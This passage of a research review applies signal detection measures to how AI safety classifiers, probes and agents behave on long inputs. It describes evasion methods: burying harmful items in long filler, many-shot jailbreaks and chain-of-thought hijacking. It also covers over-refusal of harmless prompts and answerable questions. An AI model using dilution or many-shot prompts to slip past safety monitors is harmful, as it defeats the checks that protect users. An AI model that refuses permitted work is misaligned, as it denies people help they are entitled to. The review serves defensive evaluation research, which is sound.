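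A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Simple word counts separated the same messages with a d′ of 1.73, better than the typical probe. A probe can also fail when the information is still present. Near the end of the prompt, probes trained on a model before post-training often worked poorly on the same model afterward, but new probes could still find the information. If a probe trained on short contexts fails on long ones, the researcher should therefore train another on long contexts before concluding that the model no longer encodes what is harmful.

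Placing filler after the request allows a cleaner test of what causes a threshold shift. In a model that reads from left to right, the internal states at a request's tokens depend only on those tokens and earlier ones, so text or images placed after the request can't alter them. In 14 of the 19 settings where Zhang and colleagues put the blank image after the request, the refusal threshold still shifted clearly, so the cause had to lie in later processing. In three of the five models they examined more closely, an internal signal associated with refusal had shifted before the model wrote its first word. The same reasoning applies to long filler placed after a request.

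*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a related pattern, in which the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

Recognizing harm and refusing therefore need separate measurements. Gupta and Tanwisuth say that their d′ describes how well refusals separate the two kinds of request and does not directly measure whether a model recognizes harm. A researcher can get a second d′ by asking the model about the harmfulness of the same items at the same context lengths, in separate runs so that the question doesn't influence the refusal. If both values fall, the long context has probably made harm harder to recognize. If only the d′ for refusals falls, the model still has the information but it affects the model's responses less, so training the model to recognize harm better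 probably wouldn't help much.

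## Safety classifiers on long inputs: a worked reanalysis

A safety classifier only judges whether a text is harmful, so testing one measures recognition of harm separately from refusal. Of the tests on long inputs, Chen and colleagues' test best suits a signal detection analysis because it includes results for both safe and unsafe items at every length. The test covers 13 open classifiers in 15 configurations.

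The team took short labeled texts from public safety test sets and placed each among passages from English Wikipedia. Some texts were prompts, and others were prompts with a model's response. The inputs came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The team used each text at only one length, once among random passages and once among passages on related subjects. Each length has 2,200 unsafe inputs made from 1,100 texts, and 1,600 safe inputs made from 800 texts.

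Chen and colleagues report unsafe recall, which is the hit rate H, and safe recall, which is the share of safe items classified as safe. The false-alarm rate F is 1 minus safe recall. The table compares the shortest and longest inputs using d′, c and k calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | H | F | d′ | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% → 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 | 1.41 → 2.11 |
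| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% → 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 | 1.03 → 1.67 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% → 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 | 0.45 → 0.77 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% → 44.5% | 18.5% → 10.9% | 2.09 → 1.09 | −0.15 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 1.23 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% → 32.4% | 10.6% → 5.4% | 2.20 → 1.15 | 0.15 → 1.03 | 1.25 → 1.60 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% → 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% | 1.87 → 1.33 | −0.05 → 0.17 | 0.88 → 0.84 |

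In every row except the last, sensitivity fell and the threshold rose. The same happened in all ten configurations that still flagged some of the longest inputs and gave readable outputs for almost all of them. LlamaGuard3's d′ fell by 0.78, with a margin of error of about 0.27 even if the two copies of an item always got the same verdict. Lowering its threshold until it again caught 66% of unsafe items would raise its false-alarm rate to about 26%, more than three times the rate on short inputs.

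Chen and colleagues call the decline asymmetric because unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points on average while safe recall hardly changed. (They give the average change in safe recall as −1.30 points, but the values in their table average +1.30.) The average for safe recall is misleading because it includes four classifiers with many unreadable outputs, which count as false alarms on safe items. In the other 11 configurations, average safe recall rose from 87.0% to 94.9%. That change is small, but it means the false-alarm rate fell from 13.0% to 5.1%, a 61% drop that is not much smaller than the 70% drop in hits.

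### Unreadable outputs

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's k barely moved, so its decline appears to be almost entirely a loss of sensitivity. However, 6.5% of its outputs on the longest inputs were unreadable. The scoring counts these as errors on both kinds of item, which lowers d′ by reducing hits and adding false alarms.

If the unreadable outputs were spread evenly over safe and unsafe items, leaving them out gives an H of 73.7%, an F of 14.5%, a d′ of 1.69 and a k of 1.06. Two thirds of the apparent loss of sensitivity then disappears, and the threshold has risen after all. The d′ would be 1.60 if the unreadable outputs all came from unsafe items and 2.09, higher than on short inputs, if they all came from safe items. Chen and colleagues report only one rate of unreadable outputs for safe and unsafe items combined, and only for the longest inputs, so we can't tell from their figures whether this classifier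 lost any sensitivity.

The distortion is severe for WildGuard-7B. On the longest inputs, 39.7% of its outputs were unreadable, its hit rate was 0.09% and its false-alarm rate was 43.1%. Taken at face value, these rates give a d′ of −2.95, as if the classifier had learned to flag safe texts and pass unsafe ones. Excluding the unreadable outputs, and assuming they were spread evenly across safe and unsafe texts, still gives a d′ of −1.37.

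A slightly uneven spread of unreadable outputs across safe and unsafe items explains the figures better. If 43.1% of the outputs on safe items and 37.3% of those on unsafe items were unreadable, they would account for every false alarm. WildGuard would then have flagged 2 of about 1,380 readable unsafe inputs and none of about 910 readable safe ones. It had practically stopped giving the verdict "unsafe", and two hits are too few to estimate sensitivity.

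### Two thresholds in one classifier

Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2025). The modes therefore apply two thresholds to the same judgments, much as confidence ratings do in experiments on people, and give two points on the ROC curve at each input length.

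In loose mode on the shortest inputs, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 56.5% of unsafe items and 3.6% of safe ones. In strict mode on the longest inputs, it flagged 33.5% of unsafe items and 4.8% of safe ones. The second result has fewer hits and more false alarms, so the two points can't lie on the same ROC curve. Unless the items for the longest inputs happened to be harder, the classifier lost sensitivity. This argument doesn't assume normal distributions.

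The two points also let us estimate the z-ROC slope s, which is 1.30 on the shortest inputs and 1.32 on the longest, so the safe items vary more than the unsafe ones. Sensitivity measured by d_a, which allows for this difference, fell by 30%, from 2.16 to 1.51. The strict-mode d′ in the table fell by 43%, so assuming equal spreads exaggerates the loss. Two points per length are too few to test whether the line is straight, but the close agreement between the slopes is encouraging.

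### Could the classifiers be lapsing?

Lapses that end in a "safe" answer should reduce the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by the same proportion. For each length, the table gives the percentages of the original hit rate and false-alarm rate that remained, in that order.

| Words | LlamaGuard3-8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | PolyGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 57% / 53% | 94% / 91% | 97% / 92% |
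| 4,096 | 39% / 34% | 81% / 79% | 95% / 88% |
| 16,384 | 24% / 25% | 33% / 33% | 81% / 81% |
| 32,768 | 22% / 22% | 22% / 22% | 55% / 68% |

A single lapse rate at each length, rising to 78%, accounts well for both LlamaGuard3's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The fit is less exact than it looks, because the classifier flagged only 28 safe inputs at the greatest length, so the remaining 22% could easily be 15% or 30%.

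Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version that classifies text as it arrives, fits the lapse account even better in strict mode but contradicts it in loose mode, where only 16% of the hits and 27% of the false alarms remained on the longest inputs. A classifier that has overlooked an item should miss it in both modes, so lapses would have removed the same share of hits from each. The agreement in strict mode must therefore be partly luck. LlamaGuard3 has only one threshold, so the same check isn't possible.

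The Qwen3Guard-Gen results are clearer evidence that lapses are not the whole explanation. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of unsafe items it labeled "unsafe" fell from 56.5% to 10.3%, while the share it labeled "controversial" fell only from 31.4% to 23.1%. Lapses alone would have reduced both shares by the same proportion. Many items seem instead to have moved down the scale, some from "unsafe" to "controversial" and others from "controversial" to "safe".

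PolyGuard kept 55% of its hits and 68% of its false alarms. Lapses that always end in "safe" would reduce both by the same proportion, so they fit PolyGuard less well. Lapses on 52% of inputs, with one in eight ending in "unsafe", would fit exactly, but this is weak evidence because the model has two adjustable parameters and only two rates to fit.

Some lapses remain plausible because detection varies with position. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers caught more unsafe items at the ends of an input than in the middle. For prompts, the gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. If classifiers were overlooking the middle of long inputs, they should also raise fewer false alarms on safe items there. The published results by position cover only unsafe items, so this prediction can't be checked against them.

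### Diluted text and repeated text

To separate length from dilution, the team built a second set of inputs in which copies of the unsafe item filled the whole text. The average hit rate on these fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. With Wikipedia filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Most of the fall with filler therefore comes from dilution, although repeating an item also gives a classifier many more chances to notice it.

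This control contains no safe items, so its hit rate of 67.5% isn't enough to determine d′. If the classifiers flag 5% of safe texts repeated in the same way, d′ would be 2.10, and if they flag 50%, it would be 0.45. Repeating the safe items as well would have required 6,400 more inputs.

The remaining fall of 17.9 points may be an effect of length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) supports this. In its experiment, models could attend only to the evidence and the question, with up to 30,000 masked tokens between them, and performance still dropped by at least 7.9%. But masking may itself do harm, because it leaves long gaps between visible positions, and such gaps don't occur in training. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a four-digit code in filler and asked small models for it by name. With 32,000 tokens of visible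 neutral filler, one model gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When the same filler was masked, its accuracy was about 50%.

Liu's result also raises the question of why neutral filler barely reduces a retrieval model's performance but greatly reduces a safety classifier's. The reason may be that a retrieval model is told which item to look for, whereas a classifier has to judge the whole input without knowing which part matters.

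Dilution can produce either a threshold shift or a loss of sensitivity, so it is not an alternative to them. Suppose a classifier's score for a long input is the average of a score for the item and a score for the filler. In the running example, unsafe items score 1.64 above the cutoff on average and safe items 1.28 below it. If the filler always scores 2 below the cutoff, an item has to score more than 2 above it to be flagged. H drops from 95% to 36% and F from 10% to 0.05%, but d′ is still 2.93, so dilution has caused a pure threshold shift. If the filler's score still averages 2 below the cutoff but varies between inputs as much as scores vary within each kind of item, d′ falls to 2.07. Real classifiers don't compute a plain average, but this second case matches the usual pattern in the reanalysis, in which both d′ and the false-alarm rate fell.

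### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then traced the effect of dilution through three stages in six classifiers: attention, scores and verdicts. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They measured the share of attention that the last token of the input, where the classifier forms its verdict, gave to the unsafe item. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that share shrank by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The drop is large but far smaller than the 128-fold growth in length, so the classifiers still picked out the item to a considerable extent.

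The second stage is the margin, the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". With Wikipedia filler, margins on unsafe items shrank in all six classifiers. In several classifiers, many of these margins fell below zero, so the verdict became "safe". With repeated text, attention to the item rose and margins mostly held steady.

Across the six classifiers and eight lengths, after controlling for length, attention correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with the hit rate at 0.83. The second correlation is expected, because a classifier labels an input "unsafe" when the margin is positive. Liu's retrieval results give some independent support for the first. Attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance models lost, compared with 2% to 8% for length.

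Two interventions on the classifiers provide causal evidence. In the first, the team hid all the filler, and the hit rate on inputs of 8,192 words or more rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the item and showed an equal amount of random filler, the classifiers still flagged 24.0% of inputs. In the second, they multiplied the attention to the unsafe item by eight in the 5% of attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) that picked it out most consistently. This raised the hit rate by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention to the item therefore affects the verdict, though the modest gain suggests that these heads only partly determine it.

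All these measurements come from unsafe items. Telling a raised threshold from a loss of sensitivity also requires the margins on safe items. The false-alarm rates in the first table give a partial answer. A classifier's cutoff stays at zero, so when its false-alarm rate falls, the margins of at least the highest-scoring safe items must have fallen. Running the safe items through the same analysis would show by how much.

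Chen and colleagues also found that classifiers caught 1.7 to 4.5 points more unsafe items when the filler was on a related subject. They suggest that related text keeps the classifier alert to risk, but that might also make it flag more safe items. This finding has the same gap as the earlier one, because they don't report false alarms by type of filler.

### How other detectors fail

A detector's response to length can depend on how it combines evidence from different parts of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Many were probes, trained on short inputs to read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The long inputs were requests with whole code repositories added, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The d′ and k values below are calculated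 from the detectors' error rates.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 86.3% → 0.9% | 1.1% → 0.5% | 3.40 → 0.20 | 2.31 → 2.58 |
| Probe, highest running average | 88.6% → 98.3% | 1.0% → 13.6% | 3.53 → 3.21 | 2.32 → 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 91.4% → 93.9% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 4.11 → 4.01 | 2.75 → 2.46 |

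The first probe averages its score over every token, so a short request among 900,000 tokens of code barely changes the result. The second takes the maximum of a running average over the text. This preserves the signal, but a longer text has more chances to score high by accident, so hits and false alarms both rise. This is close to a pure threshold shift, in the opposite direction from LongGuard's classifiers. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82.1% of the long harmless inputs. The prompted model performed well at lengths far beyond those in LongGuard, so dilution isn't inevitable. However, the attacks differed between the short and long sets, and the harmless inputs in the table were ordinary coding requests rather than lures.

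A detector can also lose sensitivity because of the examples it compares texts with. kNNGuard compares a text's activations with those of 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples and classifies the text by a vote among the nearest ones. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, measured the area under its ROC curve, which doesn't depend on any threshold. On harmful content, the area fell from 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for texts of more than 1,000. If safe and unsafe scores have equal spreads, d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.19. All the stored examples were short. Using longer ones for the longer texts raised the area to 0.722, so the activations still contained much of the information, but the short examples were unsuitable for classifying long texts.

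Chat models asked to pick out harmful sentences seem to adjust to how common those sentences are. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three open models numbered lists of sentences. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones lowered recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful). Ghorbanpour and Fraser conclude that the models lose sensitivity, but precision falls when harmful sentences become rarer, even if a model distinguishes them from harmless ones equally well.

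They also found that the share of sentences a model flagged stayed close to the share that were harmful. Suppose half the sentences are harmful and the model flags half of the list, including 80% of the harmful sentences. The false-alarm rate F is then 20% and d′ is 1.68. If 5% are harmful and the model flags 5% of the list, including half of the harmful sentences, F is 2.6% and d′ is 1.94. Recall and precision both fall from 80% to 50%, but d′ is slightly higher. False-alarm rates for each list length would show whether the real models behaved like this.

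### Classifiers on many-shot inputs

Chen and colleagues also tested six classifiers on 320 many-shot prompts, which averaged about 26,000 words and contained a long series of harmful example exchanges followed by a harmful request. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode flagged all of them, and PolyGuard flagged all but one. On single harmful items buried in 32,768 words of filler, the two had caught only 33.5% and 50.3%, respectively. Even LlamaGuard3 flagged 75% of the many-shot prompts. Dilution matters much less in these prompts because harmful text runs throughout them.

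Length still had a strong effect on some classifiers. The average over all six fell from 93.3% for prompts of around 4,000 words to 39.4% for the longest prompts, which had around 64,000. Since Qwen3Guard-Gen and PolyGuard missed almost nothing, the other four must have averaged only about 9% on the longest prompts.

YuFeng-XGuard flagged 10.6% of the attacks, but 88.1% of its outputs were unparseable because it had begun to follow the pattern of the examples instead of its own output format. It flagged 34 of the 38 attacks for which its output was parseable. An operator could catch most of these attacks by blocking any input that produces an unparseable output, but this would also block harmless inputs that do the same.

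None of the 320 prompts was safe, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. One suitable control would be a prompt of the same length with harmless questions and answers throughout. Another would keep the harmful examples and end with a harmless request, but the testers would first have to decide whether a classifier should flag that prompt.

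## Refusals when unrelated text is added

Hadeliya and colleagues tested four agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools such as a search engine or an email account. The tasks had up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In these tests, one model refused more and another refused less.

### Four agents on padded tasks

The tasks came from AgentHarm, whose public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. Each task has four versions, and the team used the easiest, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. A harm score between 0 and 1 measures how much of a task the agent completes, and a judge model separately labels whether the agent refused. Benign tasks measure how well the agent still works when it has no reason to refuse.

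The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Released | Harmful tasks refused | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | April 2025 | about 5% → nearly 40% | 80% → 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | about 80% → 10% or 40% | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | mostly 10–20%, with a jump near its maximum length | falls by 10 points |
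| GPT-5 | August 2025 | very high at every length | stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

The paper is inconsistent about Grok 4 Fast, whose refusal rate at 200,000 tokens drops to about 10% in the abstract but to half of the original 80% in the results section. It also puts the start of GPT-4.1-nano's rise at 10,000 tokens in one place and 50,000 in another. The direction of both changes is much more certain than their size. Even with only 44 tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's rise from 5% to 40% is about four times its standard error.

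GPT-4.1-nano's refusals did not keep rising as padding was added. It refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although its task performance continued to get worse.

GPT-5's results don't show that its safety behavior is unaffected by length. The model already refuses nearly all harmful tasks, so it has little room to refuse more, and a modest shift in its threshold would barely change its refusal rate. The team also tested benign tasks only up to 10,000 tokens because of the cost, so the false-alarm rate for longer inputs is unknown.

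Some of the refusals may have come from providers' filters instead of the models. Hadeliya and colleagues used commercial services for all four models and couldn't tell the two kinds of refusal apart. If a provider's classifier misses more harmful requests on long inputs, as many of the open classifiers did, the measured refusal rate falls even if the model hasn't changed.

### The missing false-alarm rates

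The paper's appendix plots refusals of benign tasks against length, but the text doesn't give the rates and mentions only that models such as Grok 4 Fast may refuse even benign tasks. Without those rates, we can't calculate d′ or c, but we can work out which benign refusal rates each explanation predicts.

The next table assumes, for illustration, that without padding GPT-4.1-nano refuses 1% of benign tasks and Grok 4 Fast refuses 20%. In the table, a lapse always leads to a refusal for GPT-4.1-nano and never does for Grok.

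| Explanation | GPT-4.1-nano, H 5% → 40% | Grok 4 Fast, H 80% → 40% | Grok 4 Fast, H 80% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift only | F = 17% | F = 2.6% | F = 0.2% |
| Change in sensitivity, k unchanged | F = 1% | F = 20% | impossible |
| Lapses | F = 37% | F = 10% | F = 2.5% |

For GPT-4.1-nano, the three explanations predict about 8, 0 and 16 refusals among 44 benign tasks, so even a rough curve could distinguish them. The second explanation would be surprising because it would mean that random tokens made the model much better at recognizing harmful tasks, raising d′ from 0.68 to 2.07.

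For Grok, the predictions depend heavily on which hit rate is correct. If the rate fell to 40%, the three explanations predict about 1, 9 and 4 benign refusals, which can be told apart, but not by a wide margin. If it fell to 10%, a loss of sensitivity can't fully explain the drop, because the model would then have to refuse benign tasks twice as often as harmful ones. The other two explanations would predict zero refusals and one refusal, and a test with 44 benign tasks couldn't distinguish between them.

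GPT-4.1-nano's scores suggest that its false alarms, or refusals of benign tasks, didn't rise by much. Its harm score fell to a third of its original value. If refused tasks earn nothing, the additional refusals account for a fall of 37%, so its score on the harmful tasks it still attempted must have dropped by nearly half. Its score on benign tasks also halved. If the model lost the same share of its ability on both kinds of task, that loss explains nearly all of the benign drop and leaves little room for additional refusals. This counts against frequent lapses that end in refusal. The evidence is weak because the published figures are round and agents that refuse partway through a task can earn partial credit.

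Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals in very long contexts. That is plausible for a model that receives 200,000 tokens of noise after its instructions. If the model refuses because the input looks corrupted, it should refuse benign tasks too.

### Fewer refusals without more compliance

Grok's falling refusal rate probably does not mean that long contexts make it more permissive. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes measures to make the model refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm. If those measures had become less effective, Grok would have carried out harmful tasks that it used to refuse, and its harm score would have risen. Instead, its scores on harmful and benign tasks both dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its benign score reached zero at 200,000.

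An agent that can't complete an easy harmless task is unlikely to complete a harmful one. Most of the harmful tasks that Grok no longer refused must therefore have ended in failed attempts or unusable output. The hit rate depends on how these two outcomes are counted. If an agent refuses 10 of 100 harmful tasks, tries and fails at 5, and produces gibberish on the other 85, its hit rate is 10% when everything except a refusal counts as a miss, but 67% when the gibberish is excluded. The paper's refusal rate doesn't separate failed attempts from gibberish.

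If the agent has stopped processing its tasks altogether at 200,000 tokens, it should refuse harmful and benign ones equally often. Then d′ would be zero, and the criterion would reflect only how often the model happens to produce something that looks like a refusal.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better candidate for a signal detection analysis because its benign score fell by only 10 points. Up to 50,000 tokens, its refusals of harmful tasks fell slightly and its harm score rose, so it seems to have completed some harmful tasks that it would have refused in a shorter context. Its refusals of benign tasks are again needed to tell whether it raised its threshold for refusing or became worse at recognizing harm.

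Agents can also change when they refuse. Delayed refusals, which come after the agent has used a tool, were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long contexts weaken the initial detection of harm and leave a later check to catch it. The share would also grow if immediate refusals became rarer and delayed ones did not, so researchers should report the two rates separately.

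### The kind of padding and its position

Of the four kinds of padding tested, unrelated fiction gave GPT-4.1-nano its highest harm score, followed by related encyclopedia text, random tokens and other task descriptions. The kind of padding made little difference to Grok's scores. They stayed close to its scores without padding because it refused so often, then converged as its performance collapsed. Both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it.

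These comparisons use harm scores, which fall when an agent refuses more and also when it becomes less capable. Related text, for example, might lower the score by making the danger more obvious or by distracting the model. The published results therefore don't establish how the kind or position of padding affects refusals. The rates of 5%, 40% and 80% all come from random tokens placed after the task, an unusual input that also hurt performance more than ordinary prose did.

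Putting the added text after the task is realistic, though, because an agent usually receives its task first and then accumulates search results, files and error messages. The experiment lacks a refusal rate for ordinary text in that position, measured alongside benign tasks. Running GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-V3.1 with the fiction padding after the task would provide this, since both can still complete a fair number of tasks at 100,000 tokens.

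### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Each AgentHarm task states what the agent should do, but a long document can also contain a harmful aim that no single passage states in full. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between July 2024 and December 2025 on 1,200 cases. The cases cover 100 harmful aims, either with no added text or with contexts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens made from old books. In a quarter of the cases the context states the aim openly, and in the rest the model has to infer it.

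The main measure is the "safety ratio", the share of replies that do not fully carry out the harmful aim. The inferred rows average the results across three difficulty levels.

| Models and type of aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models, stated | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| All 15 models, inferred | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-oss-120b (August 2025), inferred | 91% | 58% | 40% |
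| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), inferred | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking (September 2025), inferred | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), inferred | 8% | 19% | 22% |

Having to infer the aim lowered the safety ratio far more than length did. With no added text, the ratio was already 44 percentage points lower for inferred aims, and nearly all of the further decline came with the first 16,000 tokens. That step also includes the effect of having any filler at all, because the shortest condition had none. Between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, the average for inferred aims fell by 1.3 points. The ratio fell in 12 models, rose clearly in two and hardly changed in one.

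Fu and colleagues conclude that long contexts widen the gap between stated and inferred aims, from 44 to 53 percentage points. On the z scale the gap narrows, from about 2.9 units to 1.8, because a few percentage points near 100% correspond to a large change in evidence. Both figures are rough averages over very different models. More than half of the decline for stated aims comes from Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), whose ratio fell from 100% to 55%.

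The safety ratio counts more than refusals, so it is not a hit rate. The judge scores replies from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and every score below 5 counts as safe. This includes vague or muddled answers, and answers that contain prohibited material but miss the point of the request. If long contexts make muddled answers more common, the safety ratio understates the fall in refusals. The rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety ratio could come from more refusals or from more failures to work out the aim of the request.

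In one of the study's controls, three models had to work out harmless aims from contexts built in the same way. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 95–100% of cases at every length, and GPT-oss-20b did about as well. If GPT-oss-120b had often failed to read the context, its score would have been lower, so such failures can't explain why its safety ratio fell by half.

The same control puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, since few of those correct answers can have been refusals. But the floor effect applies here too. With so few false alarms to begin with, a higher threshold would look the same as a loss of sensitivity with k unchanged.

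For the other control, the team gave three models 100 harmless but sensitive queries at each length. GPT-oss-20b refused 4.7% of them, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) 3.3% and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 2.3%. These rates combine all three lengths, so they can't show whether refusals change with length. Separate rates for each length would not help much, because GPT-5.2's 2.3% is only seven refusals in 300 replies.

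Refusals of harmless queries help in judging a fix. A system prompt asking the models to consider the harm in the combined information raised GPT-4.1's safety ratio from 20% to 76% while its refusals of harmless queries fell to 1.7%, which looks like better discrimination. GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 78% to 99%, but its refusals of harmless queries rose to 13.3%, so a lower threshold for refusing probably explains part of the gain.

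Two methods of safety training caused a larger increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The team applied both to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (January 2025), whose safety ratio on inferred aims was 34%. The methods raised this ratio to 82% and 55%, but refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41% and 36%, respectively. On the z scale, refusals of harmless prompts rose more than the safety ratio with both methods. The two sets of prompts differ too much to calculate an exact d′, but the pattern suggests that training lowered the model's threshold for refusing rather than improving its recognition of harm.

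### Recognition and reasoning

Fu and colleagues also varied how much GPT-oss-120b reasoned before answering. More reasoning reduced the effect of a long context but did not remove it. With little reasoning, the model's safety ratio on inferred aims fell from 72% with no added text to 12% at 64,000 tokens. With a lot of reasoning, it fell from 92% to 63%.

The reasoning traces give some idea of what went wrong, though they may leave out part of what determined the answer. At 16,000 tokens and low effort, 73% of GPT-oss-20b's replies carried out the aim without any sign that the model had recognized the harm, and another 20% did so after a warning. The first kind of failure resembles weak sensitivity, and the second resembles a reluctance to refuse. At high effort, these shares fell to 13% and 10%, so most of the improvement came from a drop in the first kind.

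Long reasoning about something else can have the opposite effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that as Qwen3-14B (April 2025) reasoned for longer, a refusal-related activation weakened for harmful requests but stayed fairly stable for harmless ones. This suggests that sensitivity fell while k stayed the same.

### Non-answers to harmless questions

The steepest rise in refusals occurred in a test with no harmful requests. *Prompt Design at Scale* gave models a reference work about fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, then asked them to confirm false statements about it. For example, a question might give a star's width as 500,000 kilometers when it is 412,000 in the text, and the model should correct the figure.

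| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

The figures are the shares of replies that declined to answer, neither correcting the false statement nor agreeing with it. The increase also appeared in a fixed set of 20 questions that the models were asked at every length, so harder questions in the longer texts don't explain it. Agreement with the false statements never exceeded 8.3% for any combination of model, length and text format.

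At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku still answered about 73% of ordinary questions about the text correctly, averaged over four formats, so at most 27% of those replies were non-answers. Something about being asked to confirm a false statement made it decline much more often. It may have detected a conflict without being able to find the correct figure, although the results don't establish that.

Every question in this experiment is harmless, so if non-answers count as refusals, all of them are false alarms and there is no hit rate. Safety evidence more often lacks a false-alarm rate. The rise in Claude Haiku's non-answers could reflect a much lower threshold for declining or a loss of the information needed to answer.

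The study's other questions allow a partial analysis if "yes" means declining to answer. Declining was correct when the text never gave the requested fact. No model invented an answer in 5,760 such trials, so the hit rate was 100% throughout. The false-alarm rate is the share of answerable questions that a model declined. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was at most about 2% up to 64,000 tokens and 25% at 512,000 with text in one of the formats, so k fell from at least 2.05 to 0.67.

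That drop looks like the model became more willing to decline. It would also occur if the model applied the same standard but could no longer find many of the answers, in which case declining was reasonable. With the hit rate fixed at 100%, d′ can't be estimated, and a model that declined every question would also have a 100% hit rate.

### Refusal tests in recent system cards

System cards are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests that developers publish when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) has separate evaluations for harmful requests, benign requests and conversations with several turns. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In conversations it did about as well as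 Mythos 5. The card's table of contents lists no section on refusals by context length, and its long-context section covers a programming benchmark.

Some cards report changes in both hits and false alarms between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Code, but also refused more harmless ones. A lower threshold would produce that pattern, with or without a change in sensitivity. A developer could make the same comparison between context lengths by placing the same filler before its existing single-turn harmful and benign requests. This would give H and F for long inputs without new test items, provided that the model refused enough of the benign requests without the filler.

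## Many-shot prompts: what the published curves can and cannot show

Unlike filler from a novel, the example exchanges in a many-shot prompt show the model how the assistant has been replying. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that when the assistant in the examples answers harmful requests, models become much more likely to answer a new one. Most of its experiments used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company warned other developers before publication and added protections to its own systems, so the figures describe older models. The measurement problem remains, because the published curves don't show whether the examples made models more willing to answer any request or worse at telling which requests are harmful.

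### The power law and its replications

Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to 0.4% of requests involving deception after one example, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205. For violent or hateful requests, the figures were 0%, 4% and 39%.

The team also used a more sensitive measure. They took a harmful reply written in advance and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. The negative logarithm of this probability, called the negative log-likelihood, is high when the model is unlikely to give the reply. It can register a change well before any harmful reply turns up in a sample. Averaged over requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

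−ln P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K

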